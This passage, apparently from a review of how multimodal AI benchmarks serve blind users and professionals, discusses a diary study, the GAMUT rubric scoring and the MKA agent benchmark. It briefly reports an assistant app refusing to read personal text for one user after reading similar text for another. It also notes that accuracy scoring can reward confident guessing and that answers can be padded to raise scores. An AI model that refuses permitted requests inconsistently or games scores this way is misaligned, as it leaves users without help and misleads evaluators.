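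Users also missed many of the app's mistakes. On average, they rated it 3.76 out of 5 for trust and 4.13 for satisfaction, and they gave one of the two lowest trust ratings in only 26 of 446 complete entries. Low ratings typically came from people who had discovered a mistake by acting on an answer or asking a sighted person. One participant asked whether a cheese had blue mould, and the app said it had none, but a friend could see the mould. High user ratings, like preference votes, are therefore weak evidence of accuracy.

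*Beyond Being Accurate* (2026), a study of 3D modelling by blind and low-vision people, calls this a "fundamental verification challenge". According to *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (2025), blind people check descriptions by using other senses, retaking photographs from different angles and comparing several apps. These checks take time and don't always work. Garg and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which blind participants caught only about half of an object recogniser's errors.

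### What users want besides a correct answer

Participants in the diary study wanted the app to say when it was unsure. One suggested that it say something was "probably" the case instead of stating it as fact. An accuracy score that gives zero to both a wrong answer and an admission of doubt encourages guessing instead, because a guess can raise the score but not lower it. Other participants wanted help with the camera, such as a warning that a receipt was upside down.

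A single reference answer can't suit all the participants, because they also differed in how much detail they wanted. A potter asked question after question about how his sculptures looked to sighted people, while another participant disliked having to prompt the app for information.

Refusals also frustrated participants. The app read out one participant's letter, including salary details, but refused to read similar personal information for another. About 16.5% of diary entries contained sensitive material such as medical or financial information. Public benchmarks probably underrepresent such requests. Gurari and colleagues, for example, removed photographs that showed addresses, prescriptions or faces to protect the people who took them.

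Some researchers have tried to build users' preferences into the reference answers. *PAVE* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) revised the answers to 4,762 questions about videos that blind and low-vision people had filmed from their own point of view. Someone who asks whether there is a mug on the table may only need a "yes", but if they want to pick it up, they need to know where it is in relation to them. The revised answers are meant to give the right direction and distance, express uncertainty, and include enough detail to act on without unnecessary words. Models trained on them were 0.8–4.3% more accurate than models trained on the original answers, and their answers were up to 50.8% shorter.

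The criteria came from earlier research with blind users, but GPT-4o-mini applied them, Gemini 3.6 Flash rewrote the answers that fell short, and four people then checked the results. Kim, An and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Vision-Language Models Ready to Guide Blind and Low-Vision Individuals?*, similarly used a study of blind people's navigation preferences to develop an automatic grader. Such graders make user preferences easy to apply to many answers, but they can also repeat a misunderstanding thousands of times. According to *VIABench* (2026), a set of videos for testing visual assistance, even a high score doesn't guarantee that a model is ready for real use, where one small misjudgement could endanger a blind person.

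### Grading completeness with a rubric

An answer can be correct and still leave out most of what the person needed. Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation*, address this with GAMUT, a benchmark from Meta that grades answers against a rubric, or list of criteria. It has 1,813 questions about photographs, roughly 80% of them taken with smart glasses. One photograph shows jollof rice, and the question asks what the dish is, what goes into it and how to prepare it. The rubric breaks a complete answer into separate checks:

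| Part of the answer | What the judge model checks |
|---|---|
| Name of the dish | Whether the answer gives it |
| Core ingredients | Whether the answer names each one |
| Supporting ingredients | Whether it names enough of them, with extra credit for each |
| Preparation | Whether it includes each step, and whether the steps are in order |

The rule for supporting ingredients is something a single reference answer can't express. Two answers can name different ingredients and both be good enough. The judge marks each check as met, partly met, missing or contradicted, and the score for a group of checks is:

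score = (met + 0.5 × partly met − 2 × contradicted) / (met + partly met + missing + 2 × contradicted)

GAMUT calculates this separately for essential, valuable and background content, which count for 60%, 30% and 10% of the total. If an answer meets four of six essential checks, partly meets one and misses one, its essential score is 4.5 / 6 = 0.75. A wrong guess at the missing fact would have lowered the score to (4.5 − 2) / 7 = 0.36, and a correct guess would have raised it to 5.5 / 6 = 0.92. Guessing here would therefore raise the expected score only if the model had at least a 70% chance of being right.

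Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of 14 models, at 58.7%. Its answers omitted 29.2% of the facts in the rubrics but contradicted only 4.1%. The size of the penalty for contradictions can affect the ranking. Gemini 2.5 Pro fully met 52.1% of the checks and Claude Opus 4.8 only 45.3%, but Gemini 2.5 Pro contradicted the rubric more than twice as often. If all checks were weighted equally, it would lead Claude by about 6 points without the penalty and trail by about 2 with it. Claude leads 53.1% to 51.8% in the published scores, which include the penalty and weight checks by importance.

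Gemini 3.1 Pro also drafted the questions and rubrics and served as the main judge. Claude Opus 4.8 ranked the 14 models in the same order when it was the judge, so bias in Gemini's judging is unlikely to explain its lead. But both judges used the same rubrics, which may have favoured Gemini's answers if some of its original criteria for a complete answer survived several rounds of human revision.

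GAMUT's photographs are realistic, but its questions are simulated, unlike those in VisionArena, which users asked for their own purposes. GAMUT also doesn't penalize length, so a model could raise its score by adding facts that a blind person in a shop would not want to listen to.

### Rubrics for professional work

Google DeepMind's Multimodal Knowledge Agent benchmark (MKA) uses rubrics to grade whole pieces of work. *MKA* (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, 2026) describes 200 private tasks, 20 in each of ten industries, created by professionals with at least five years' experience. The model works as an agent, meaning it can use tools over many steps. For each task, it receives about seven files, such as floor plans, scans or maps, and usually has to produce a document, spreadsheet or presentation. In one of ten additional public examples, the agent has to trace staff movements between 15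 departments across two charts and present the results in a company-branded workbook.

Each task has an average of 71.4 criteria, which the professionals weighted from 1 to 5:

task score = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all the criteria

An agent that meets criteria with weights of 5 and 3 but fails one with a weight of 2 scores 80%. The judge model, GPT-6 Luna, opens the finished files, looks at the pages and runs code to inspect details such as spreadsheet formulas. The headline score leaves out criteria that each of four earlier models met in at least two of three attempts.

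| Model | Harder criteria | All criteria | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 56.6% | 73.3% | $35.28 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 54.3% | 71.9% | $5.63 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 53.0% | 71.0% | $10.29 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.2% | 69.3% | $6.03 |

The differences between the top three models on the harder criteria are small enough to be due to chance. Artificial Analysis' *Multimodal Knowledge Agent (MKA) benchmark* (2026) also reports which model led in each industry, with Gemini 4 Carbon first in healthcare and Claude Opus 5.5 first in construction. The margin of error on Claude Fable 5.2's score is 3.6 points with 200 tasks. It would be about 11 points with 20 tasks if scores varied as much from task to task, so narrow leads within one industry could also be due to chance.

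A long rubric reduces the effect of any single mistake by the test's makers. A wrong reference answer invalidates a whole VQA item, while a faulty criterion in MKA typically affects only one or two per cent of a task's score. But a neatly formatted building estimate could meet most of its criteria and still be unusable because one measurement is badly wrong, so a score of 73% does not mean that a client could use 73% of the reports.

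Requiring work to meet every criterion would also make the score too sensitive to the judge's errors. In a comparison with human experts, the judge wrongly failed 2.1% of the criteria that the experts had passed. If such errors were independent, flawless work with 71 criteria would pass them all only about 22% of the time (0.979⁷¹). Singh and colleagues avoid an all-or-nothing score for this reason. They also ran each model only once per task, so MKA doesn't measure the consistency that VIALS-AA rewards.

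The judge's verdicts agreed with the experts' 96.2% of the time, and the experts agreed with one another 99.8% of the time. Agreement is easier when a criterion includes the expected number than when it concerns whether a report is persuasive. The comparison covered 50 tasks and only criteria with weights of 3 to 5, so it provides less evidence about minor formatting checks.

High agreement also can't show that the experts chose the right criteria. A second professional reviewed every task, but outsiders can inspect only the ten public examples, so they have to trust that the private rubrics give proper weight to what a client would care about.

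### Relevance and the causes of failure

Usage studies are the most direct way to find out whether a benchmark tests the right things. About 28% of the answerable questions in the diary study were requests to read text or graphics, more than any other type. Only 0.4% of SEED-Bench items test text recognition, so its average score barely reflects what these users asked for most.

It is harder to show that a higher benchmark score leads to better help. In an earlier diary study by the same group, users of an app with an older captioning model rated their satisfaction at 2.76 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.13 for the GPT-4o app. This suggests that better models help, although the app had also gained a chat feature. A stronger test would give the same people several models with different benchmark scores and record whether they bought the right product or found the right gate. Medicine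 needs similar trials with clinicians, especially since a text-only model topped a chest X-ray benchmark.

Studies of use are much less informative about why a model failed. If an app misreads a medicine dose, the photograph may have been blurred, the vision encoder may have failed to capture the digits, or the language model may have guessed a common dose. A user's diary entry would describe the same error in each case. To separate the causes, researchers have to change one part of the task and see how the model's answer changes.

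Chen and colleagues rewrote GAMUT's questions to name the object in the photograph, then removed the photograph and stopped checking whether answers named the object. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose from 58.7% to 73.7%, so failure to identify the object explains part of its shortfall, and gaps in the content of its answers explain most of the rest. GPT-4o gained 22.3 points but Claude Opus 4.8 gained only 6.8, which suggests the two models had different weaknesses.

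In MKA, Singh and colleagues took away Gemini 4 Carbon's tool for viewing images but let it keep the files and its coding tools. Its average score on the harder criteria fell by only 5.9 points, partly because it wrote programs to measure drawings or convert them into patterns of text characters. But in case studies with photographs and medical scans, where these workarounds failed, scores fell by 34 to 72 points.
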